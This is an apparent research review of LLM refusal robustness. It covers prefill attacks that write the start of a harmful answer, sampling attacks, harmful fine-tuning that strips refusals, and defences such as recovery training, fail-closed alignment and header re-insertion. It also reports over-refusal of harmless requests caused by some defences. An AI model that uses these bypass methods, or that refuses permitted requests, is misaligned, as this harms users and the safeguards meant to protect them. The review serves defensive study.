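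In their main experiment, they introduced the tags and other safety data at the beginning of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. On standard harmful requests, SafeBeam worked best with tags from the beginning. With ordinary sampling, the later starts usually gave safer models. With SafeBeam, the later starts also did better on requests with added text that an algorithm had optimised against each model. Models that started later also saw less safety data, but safety didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount, so timing itself seems to matter.

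Sam and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens and say they used the same settings as Maini and colleagues. They ran no multi-turn test. Because SafeBeam checks repeatedly, there is good reason to expect its control to last longer than that of a single "good" token, but neither group measured this in a long answer or a conversation.

A tag can also introduce a speaker instead of rating the text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents. Another model wrote the reflections to express a chosen set of values. A special assistant token came before each reflection, and the same token comes before the finished chatbot's answers, so it resembles a control token for a character.

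In models with 3 billion parameters, the reflections lowered the average attack success rate across eight benchmarks, two of which used attacks adapted to the model. Adding reflections in just the last stage of pretraining was enough to lower the rate, but only models that had them from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and the later chat training used single-turn conversations, so neither stage trained the character over many turns.

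Castillo and colleagues take the control signal out of the text altogether. Their model, Mancelle-3B, processes the signal in a separate encoder. The part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output, but the text can't change that output. The model uses 844 labels instead of two, each standing for a group of related features of meaning. During pretraining, every segment of roughly 256 tokens had its own signal. The researchers also spliced segments together so that the preceding text would be a poorer guide to what came next than the signal.

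This design addresses both weaknesses of the single "good" token, because the signal can be renewed for each segment and doesn't compete with the text for attention in the same channel. Steering in Mancelle-3B remained effective under optimised prompts and trained soft prefixes that defeated other steering methods on comparable models. The text may still influence the steering indirectly, because the model predicts the next segment's features from what it has written so far unless a developer sets them.

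### A safety patch for a finished model

All these methods require control over pretraining. *Patching LLM Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for models that customers already have. If a company has built a safer version of a model but can't release it yet, it could send customers a soft prefix that makes the old model behave more like the new one.

The patch consists of 50 trained vectors. For LLaMA-2 7B that comes to about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameters. Li and Liang's prefixes enter the model at every layer, but the patch enters only at the input, in front of the prompt. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ are the two models' next-token predictions, the aim is to find the patch $P$ that minimises the average divergence over a set of prompts $x$:

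$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid P, x)\big)\right]$$

The patch's vectors start as copies of the model's vectors for a written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses". Training then has two stages. In the first, the safer model answers each prompt, and training adjusts the patch until the old model tends to produce the same answer. The second stage uses pairs of answers, one from each model, that differ clearly in safety, and trains the patch to favour the safer one. The first stage alone left toxicity close to its original level, while the second alone reduced toxicity but badly damaged fluency.

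To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues generated five continuations of each prompt from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Unpatched | Patched | Safer model | Perplexity, unpatched → patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 92.5 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 8.80 → 10.79 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 85.8 | 23.3 | 17.5 | 8.20 → 13.87 |
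| Aya-23 8B | 88.3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.92 → 12.99 |

With a written safety instruction, the figure was still between 83% and 90%, so the trained vectors had a much larger effect than the instruction. The patch also reduced toxicity on a second set of prompts that it hadn't been trained on.

For gender bias, the patch reduced the share of sentences with gendered words from 40–44% to zero on three models. The printed examples suggest that it also makes responses to different prompts more alike, which perplexity doesn't detect. One prompt is about a friend who likes grey and another is about a friend who likes collecting, yet the patched Vicuna 7B continues both with "is very social and outgoing" and then nearly the same list of traits.

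In the refusal experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned three models to be compliant, after which they gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests. The patch reduced this to 0% on all three models, compared with 28–57% for a written instruction. But the patch was trained on refusals, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. The study didn't test for over-refusal. For all three models, the reported perplexities of the patched and safer versions match to four decimal places even though their printed refusals are worded differently, so those figures may contain an error.

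A patch can lose most of its effect when a second patch follows it. In one experiment on LLaMA-2 7B, a bias patch alone cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 34% to 0.8%. With a toxicity patch before the bias patch, the share was 5.6%. With the toxicity patch between the bias patch and the prompt, it was 28%, almost as high as with the toxicity patch alone. Fifty extra vectors add little distance, so interference between the patches is a more likely cause than attention dilution.

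Arif and colleagues don't state how long the evaluated answers were, and the examples they print are at most a few dozen words long. They sent each harmful request once, without adapting it to defeat the patch, and ran no multi-turn test. Their tests therefore don't measure how durable the patch is over long answers, in conversation or under deliberate attack.

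## Refusals that depend on the first words of the answer

Most chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests through ordinary safety training, without special tags or patches. Qi and colleagues argued in June 2024 that this training also works largely through a prefix, the opening words of the refusal. On their 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

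### A refusal opening without safety training

To measure the effect of the opening words alone, Qi and colleagues tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They wrote the first words of each reply and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Opening written for the model | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
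|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the base models did about as well as their safety-trained versions, which, without a supplied opening, gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. An apology alone worked less well, probably because people who apologize often go on to help, whereas someone who writes "I cannot" is committed to explaining why.

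Forcing every answer to open with a refusal is not a usable safety method, since it would also turn away harmless requests. But the experiment suggests that safety training needs to add a tendency to start a refusal when a request is harmful. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, because the ordinary text they were trained on contains plenty of them.

Attention dilution may matter less for refusals than it did in the 512-token tests of sentiment and topic. Each sentence of a refusal gives the model more refusing text to continue from, and the model can stop once it has given its reasons. For example, Llama-2's refusal to explain how to break into a house was 325 tokens long.

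### How far into the answer the training reaches

The base-model experiment shows that safety training could succeed by changing only the first few tokens. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of the same harmful answers, which came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens, where the safety-trained model is about to refuse and the base model isn't, and much lower afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

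However, a divergence of 0.5 is not negligible. If safety training raised the chance of breaking off at a given token from 1% to 20%, that change alone would produce a divergence of about 0.43. The curve can't show whether the difference remaining late in the answer is a tendency to refuse or just a different style of writing. Style is probably part of it, because when Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a base model most often favoured over its safety-trained counterpart, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

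Qi and colleagues tested this dependence directly by prefilling safety-trained models' replies with the first $k$ tokens of harmful answers and letting the models continue. As $k$ increased, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%, even though the models could have stopped at any later token.

A harmful opening can also arise without prefilling. If someone samples many replies to the same request at varied settings, some may start differently by chance. Other attacks optimise the wording of the request to make an agreeable opening more likely. Further training can also remove the refusal opening. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

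### Who can write the opening

Prefilling is always possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. For other models, it depends on whether the company's interface allows it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, note that several providers' interfaces do.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefilling to developers for fixing the format of an answer or keeping Claude in character during role play. Anthropic withdrew the feature with Claude 4.6, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows that prefilling still can't be used with its newest models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 warn that prefilling code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor, Haiku 5.5.

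That leaves the older Claude models, which become fewer each month. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Haiku 4.5 as active. But Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and a week before that date it announced that it would also retire Opus 4.5.

Blocking prefills removes the easiest way to replace the answer's opening, but it doesn't change how the model behaves after a bad opening. Repeated sampling and optimised requests could still produce one.

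### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, in which models rarely encounter answers with harmful openings and so don't learn what to do after one. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model is rewarded for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise later in the answer.

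Lyu and colleagues add an explanation, based on autoregressive consistency, for why training on complete refusals should change the early tokens most. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following a gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. They argue that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to this gradient because the base model already expects them.

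The argument assumes that the base model meets their formal definition of consistency on the example answers, so every token after position $t_c$ has a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The model produces its probabilities $p$ by applying softmax to a vector of scores $z$. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly matter. In matrix form, the effect of the scores on the probabilities is

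$$A = \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}, \qquad \|A\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the parameters, the late probabilities respond to them by less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. In supervised fine-tuning on an answer of $T$ tokens, all the tokens after $t_c$ together then contribute a gradient of at most

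$$(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

Lyu and colleagues derive a similar limit for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, in this case a refusal and a harmful answer. They then extend the result to many updates. Each update barely changes the probabilities of tokens late in the answer, so the next update also has little effect on them. At the end of training, the model's predictions for those tokens are still close to the base model's.

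One condition weakens the proof somewhat. The proof limits total training in advance so that the late predictions can't move by more than a chosen tolerance, and it assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens within that limit.

The larger problem is the assumption about probabilities, which Lyu and colleagues checked on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They present this pattern as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. The pattern supports the direction of the argument, because later tokens are easier to predict than the first ones.

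But at a probability of 0.5 the theorem is almost uninformative. Setting $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives an upper limit of 1 for $\|A\|_F^2$, but the value is only 0.25 even for a 50/50 choice between two tokens, where small changes in the scores matter a great deal. Late tokens also still get a substantial push in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5. A typical late token therefore gets about half the 0.98 push of a first token with a probability of 2%, and a 325-token refusal has some 300 late tokens. Their pushes may partly cancel out, but predictability at this level can't by itself explain why the early tokens dominate.

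Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, avoids this difficulty by asking whether a token affects the harmfulness of the answer, which is a separate matter from how predictable it is. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the whole answer given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that, when training aims to reduce expected harm, the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

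The covariance is large only if different tokens lead to different amounts of harm. If a reply that starts with "I" has an expected harm of 0.02 and one that starts with "Sure" has 0.9, the gradient at that position can be large. After "I cannot help with that", the model may have ten plausible ways to go on, all with an expected harm of about 0.01. The next word is hard to predict, but the choice makes no difference to safety, so the gradient is close to zero.

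Young proves that the gradient is exactly zero beyond the "harm horizon", the point after which no token changes the outcome. Real answers may have no such sharp point, since a reply can begin with an apology and still turn harmful. In that case, the theory predicts weak gradients at later positions. The theory applies to training that scores whole answers, as RLHF does. Supervised fine-tuning rewards exact wording, so Young's result doesn't fix Lyu and colleagues' argument for that method.

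Young also concludes that late predictions stay close to the base model's, but the argument treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A Transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening could change later predictions too.

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position itself. In their account, an early token keeps a strong gradient because its chain of dependencies is short, and it also forms part of the context for every later token. A later token's gradient weakens as it passes through attention over a longer context.

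These explanations differ on how well training can teach a late token that the model doesn't expect and that makes the answer safer, such as "Sorry" after 50 tokens of harmful instructions. On Bach and colleagues' account, training should have trouble teaching it because it comes late. On the other two accounts, training should teach it well if the examples include it. Qi and colleagues' results with recovery training favour the second prediction, since examples of this kind changed the model's behaviour deeper into the answer. Bach and colleagues mainly measured what trained models predict, rather than the size of the gradients, so their results don't show which prediction is right.

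On balance, Qi and colleagues' explanation has the most support and needs the fewest assumptions. Ordinary safety training contains few examples of recovery, and adding them helps. The gradient arguments mainly help explain why more of the usual training wouldn't be enough. After Lyu and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B further on ordinary refusals, prefills of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75–84% of the time. They counted a prefill as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, which may overstate the harm.

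### Whether newer models are still shallow

Bach and colleagues tested prefilling on four safety-trained models released between 2023 and 2025. They also trained each model to give less probability to the tokens that its base version favoured in harmful contexts. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this extra training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
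| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

The three newer models were far more vulnerable than Llama-2 before the extra training. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the prefill. In a separate experiment with prefills of only four tokens, it was 47.5% for Llama 3.1. Differences in prefill length also make results from different studies hard to compare. Bach and colleagues' 23% for Llama-2 is less than half the rate Qi and colleagues found with longer prefills, and the two groups also used different requests.

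In the four-token experiment, Bach and colleagues also applied the penalty while the model was writing, with no extra training. This reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% and kept the divergence from the base model between 6 and 10 for the first 19 tokens. The result is good evidence that changing later predictions can stop prefilling attacks. But the intervention is heavy, since even the low end of that range is more than three times the divergence that ordinary safety training produces at the first token. Most scores on tests of general ability changed by less than two points, but those tests don't measure over-refusal, which is the most likely side effect.

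Of Qwen 3's 384 prefilled replies, 145 contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful. The reasoning typically came after the harmful content. With the extra training, 231 replies contained such reasoning, and 196 of those replies were safe.

Struppek and colleagues ran a much larger test on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and 23 kinds of opening, each in five wordings, and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it gave substantial help. With the most effective kind of opening for each model, success rates for large recent models mostly ranged from 74% to over 90%. When one success among all 115 attempts was enough, nearly every model came close to 100%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

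The figures near 100% are for an attacker who tries many times, and some of these models would produce harmful answers to such an attacker even without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in 115 attempts without prefilling. There are also signs of progress. Prefilling a generic agreement to help, the simplest kind of opening, succeeded on average for only 19.6% of requests across six large recent models. This makes it unlikely that a few tokens of refusal are the only protection these models have.

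The most resistant models reason at length before they answer. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the attack success rate over all 115 attempts was 75%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it was 25% when the prefilled text was in the reasoning, but at least 99% when it was in the final answer. In several other reasoning models, a successful prefill led to harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained the detailed information, although a test of the final answer alone would have recorded a refusal.

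*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as normal in current models, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this. It also reports that training a model to assess each request before replying moved the largest divergence away from the first few tokens, towards the point where the model commits to a decision. Outsiders can't check whether the leading closed models are shallow in Qi and colleagues' original sense, because the divergence curve requires full next-token predictions from both the finished model and its base version, which the companies don't release.

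## Harmful text that appears after a refusal has begun

Models tend to continue a refusal once they have begun it, but the same tendency could make them continue harmful text that appears later in the answer. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues found that a refusal gave almost no protection against harmful text placed after it. Training models to recover helped a great deal, but this kind of training also caused many needless refusals in some models.

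### An interrupted refusal

In each test, the researchers cut off a refusal at a random point, added the start of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. The main model was the chat version of Llama-2 7B, further trained on ordinary refusals. On 330 harmful requests, this model continued harmfully in 76.6% of cases when the added text was 25 tokens and 85.8% when it was 100 tokens.

Prefills of the same lengths had succeeded about as often on this model (75–84%). The differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the refusal before the harmful text had no measurable effect.

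The scoring may exaggerate the failure, because it only checks for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. A model that has already written "I cannot" might return to safe text without repeating the phrase, for example by explaining why the request is dangerous, and this would still count as a successful attack. The results are also averaged over random positions, so they don't show whether a long refusal protects better than a short one.

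*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) supports the idea that ordinary continuation is responsible, though its experiments used only prefills. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled text raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not. A base model with no safety training depended on the prefill in the same way. The safety-trained model still represented the requests as harmful, so it wasn't failing to recognise them.

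### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues had proposed recovery training two years earlier. They pointed out that, in the extreme case, safety training could suppress only the first token of a harmful answer. The model would then always finish a harmful answer that someone else had started, even though it would never start one itself.

To prevent this, they trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse immediately. Otherwise, the reply already contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model was trained to continue with the refusal. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own original answers, to change its other behaviour as little as possible.

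This training reduced the success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5%. It also helped against attacks that don't write any of the answer. The success rate of an attack that varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same 330 requests. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

The harmful text in these examples always comes at the start of the reply. A model could learn to abandon an answer that starts with harmful text without learning what to do when a refusal turns harmful partway through.

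### Training on the worst insertion point

Lyu and colleagues therefore trained on interrupted refusals. For each harmful request $x$ with refusal $r$, they inserted 50 harmful tokens at 32 random points in the refusal, which gave a set $A$ of partial answers. They then chose the partial answer from which the current model was most inclined to continue harmfully, and trained the model to produce the refusal from there:

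$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, \tau^*)\right], \qquad \tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in A}\,\big[H_\theta(\tau) - R_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\tau$ for a partial answer. $H_\theta(\tau)$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the same average for the most likely of four short refusal openings. If the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 and the refusal tokens 0.05, $H_\theta(\tau) - R_\theta(\tau)$ is about 2.3. The worst point depends on the current model, so it can move during training.

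The table compares this method with recovery training on harmful openings. It shows the attack success rate as the harmful text grows from 25 to 100 tokens.

| Model | Training | Harmful text inside a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Ordinary refusals | 76.6 → 85.8 | 75.3 → 84.3 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Harmful openings | 18.4 → 34.3 | 3.8 → 20.9 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Worst insertion point | 2.7 → 5.9 | 6.5 → 21.2 |
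| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful openings | 18.3 → 35.3 | 1.3 → 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Worst insertion point | 1.9 → 10.4 | 1.6 → 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful openings | 13.2 → 24.8 | 7.1 → 22.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Worst insertion point | 0.3 → 6.6 | 13.8 → 29.2 |

Recovering from harmful text in one position doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from it in another. Training on harmful openings removed most of the failures in interrupted refusals, but on Llama-2, 25 tokens of harmful text still succeeded almost five times as often inside a refusal as at the start. After training on the worst insertion point, harmful text succeeded less often inside a refusal than at the start on Llama-2. Against prefills, this training did about as well as training on harmful openings, or better, on the two Llama models, but it did worse on Gemma 2 at every length, by about five to seven points.

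Under every kind of training, the success rate also rises with the amount of harmful text. Both recovery methods were trained on exactly 50 harmful tokens, and on Llama-2 about 21% of 100-token prefills succeeded against each. Qi and colleagues' original recipe varied the length up to 100 tokens, so it might have resisted long prefills better than the version compared here.

It isn't clear how much the search for the worst insertion point contributes, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on refusals interrupted at random points. Choosing points at random might give most of the benefit with less computation.

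### What recovery training costs

Lyu and colleagues included ordinary requests in training to preserve the model's usefulness but report no scores for general ability or over-refusal. In Qi and colleagues' test of usefulness, a judge preferred the Llama-2 model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before recovery training and 49.5% afterward.

That small loss may not be typical. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery training on five models. They measured over-refusal with 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and quality with a ten-point conversation test.

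| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 72 → 30 | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 → 26 | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 → 40 | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 100 | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94 → 98 | 7.0 → 4.8 |

Gemma 2 9B appears to avoid this drawback, but recovery training also gave it little protection, lowering the average success rate of six attacks only from 47.5% to 39.6%. The Llama-2 results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding, because a test made up mostly of everyday requests can miss a model's new reluctance to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

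One remedy is to train models to recover in both directions. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models are also easily misled. When the researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of a much weaker model's reasoning, its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%.

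During training, the researchers started some harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and some harmless requests with overcautious reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer, so the model had to override the bad start in both cases and couldn't succeed by always refusing. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without these bad starts, safety scores improved by 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. Helpfulness on harmless requests improved by 7.8%, and mathematical ability did not decline. The models also stayed safe when the researchers repeatedly tried to override their reasoning, a more demanding test than a single bad opening.

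When training rewards only the final answer, a model can reason through the harmful details, then refuse, and still earn the reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of bad starts in half its training data but also rewards the model for safe reasoning.

### Whether late harmful text can arise without an attacker

Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't insert harmful text after a refusal has begun. People who run an open model can, but they have little reason to, because they could just as easily delete the refusal, and a prefill works about as well. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing what happens if the model's own output goes wrong than for modeling a likely attack.

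Late failures seem less common than early ones. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that most unsafe answers in existing safety datasets become harmful near the start, and few begin with a long safe passage. To study late failures, the researchers had the model Ling-3.0-flash continue safe openings of answers to 500 requests, eight times each. Another model judged about 12% of the continuations unsafe, although nobody had inserted anything harmful.

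This shows that a safe opening doesn't always keep the rest of the answer safe, but 12% is not an estimate for normal use, because the researchers drew 350 of the 500 examples from unsafe cases. The openings were also safe text of any kind, not specifically refusals. A refusal constrains what the model writes next much more clearly than a paragraph of background information does, so the rate after a refusal could be far lower.

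Random sampling may also lead from a refusal to harmful text, because one unlikely token can change the direction of the text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more probable. For each model, the study sampled ten answers to each of a set of requests that the model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. Depending on the model, 14.5–38.2% of these requests got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. These answers weren't necessarily harmful, and many may have departed from the refusal at the first word, so the experiment doesn't show how often sampling breaks a refusal already under way.

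Their remedy is to check whether the model's most likely answer is a refusal and, if so, return it instead of a random sample. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It also prevents random sampling from picking an unlucky token later in the refusal.

A system can also check for late harm during generation. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a method that checks the partial answer at a random 20% of its tokens and replaces it with a fixed refusal if a check detects harm. The opening matters less here because the checks continue throughout the answer. The SingProbe detector, which uses the model's internal state, can give some warning in advance. Its score at the end of a safe opening distinguished openings after which about 2% of continuations became unsafe from those after which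 43% did.

### Strengthening refusal inside the model

Other defences are designed to make refusal itself harder to suppress. Coalson and Hong build on the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Removing that direction makes the models comply with harmful requests. All six jailbreaks in the study weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

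They call such models "fail-open" because if one part fails, the model gives a harmful answer. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, gives the model several independent ways to refuse. They find the direction that refusal depends on, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They do this ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. Across five models, the average success rate of the six jailbreaks fell to 1.6%, compared with 11.1% after recovery training. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average.

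The results against prefills varied much more between models. The average success rate of prefills of 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. On both Gemma 2 models and Qwen 2.5 14B, the rate was at most 5.5% and stayed stable as the prefill grew, but on Llama 3 8B it was still 83.5–87.5%. Yet Llama 3 had learned the backup refusals well, since removing all ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. Evidently, a model that has several ways to refuse a request may not use any of them once a harmful answer has begun.

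In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured two signals in the model's internal state as a prefill got longer: a refusal signal, related to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, related to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened along the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above its usual level for such requests. This resembles the fading of a prefix over a long text, although the cause could be the content of the prefill as well as its length.

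The J-Anchor defence records both signals just before the answer begins, then adds to the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. It does not require retraining the model. Prefills of 500 tokens, about as long as the longest texts in the sentiment and topic tests, succeeded 83–94% of the time on three models without the defence and at most 2.5% with it. On Qwen 3 8B, the success rate on one set of requests fell from 90.7% to 11.5%. Over-refusal rose by at most about five points on the three main models, and scores on mathematics problems stayed close to those of the undefended models.

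The correction has to continue while the model writes. On Qwen 3.5 4B, correcting the signal only during the prefill left an attack success rate of 18.2% on one set of requests. Correcting it only while the model wrote left 4.8%, and doing both left 0%. It is less clear why the correction works on Gemma 4, where adding signals in random directions worked almost as well.

J-Anchor acts only if the model detects risk in the request at the start, so it does not help when a seemingly harmless request leads to harmful text later. Yang, Zhao and Li also placed the harmful text at the start of the answer, as Coalson and Hong did in their prefill test. J-Anchor might also work on an interrupted refusal, because it takes its target from the request and keeps correcting throughout the answer, but checking this would require a test like Lyu and colleagues'.

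## Repeating the assistant header during a long answer

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special tokens marking who is speaking. Before each reply, the chat software inserts the assistant header, a few tokens that typically close the user's turn and name the next speaker as "assistant" or "model". In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that inserting this header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

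They attribute the effect to safety training. In the usual training examples, a refusal comes directly after the header, so that is where the model learns to decide whether to refuse. The header becomes something like a control token for that decision, although nobody designed it as one. If the header appears again 500 tokens into a harmful answer, the model decides again, this time based on the answer so far as well as the request.

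The header may also help by starting a new turn. Partway through a list of instructions, the most natural continuation is the next instruction, but a refusal is normal at the start of a reply, so the model's tendency to stay consistent has less effect there.

Measurements inside the models support the first explanation. In Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active at the inserted header. In Llama 3.1 8B, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at an inserted header but harder to tell apart at the latest ordinary token.

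### Two versions of the method

The simpler version needs no training. About every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer, which never contains the extra header.

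The other version uses a classifier and generates no extra text. It inserts the header, takes the model's internal state $h$ at one of the header's tokens, and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. If the probability is too high, the system stops the answer.

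Zhang and colleagues trained this classifier on 30,000 answers, a third of them harmful, sampling each answer every 25 tokens up to the 500th. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out answers across several model families. The word "assistant" within the header often gave the clearest signal. Other special tokens from the header also worked much better than an ordinary line break.

### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

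To test the method deep into an answer, the researchers needed long harmful texts, which safety-trained models rarely write. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models' replies with up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills on two of the four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest requests that each check wrongly flagged. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Self-reflection means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are separate models trained to detect harmful text.

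| Defence | AdvBench refused (%) | HEx-PHI refused (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | no check |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 | no check |
| Self-reflection | 99.2 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.6 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99.6 | 95.6 | 8.6 |
| Header with lookahead | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Header with classifier | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |

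Recovery training still helped a great deal at this depth. Qi and colleagues' original recipe used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens, so some of the effect carried over to prefills five times as long. But the effect kept weakening as the prefills grew, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. *SafeThinker* (2026) also reports that existing defences degrade rapidly with longer prefills.

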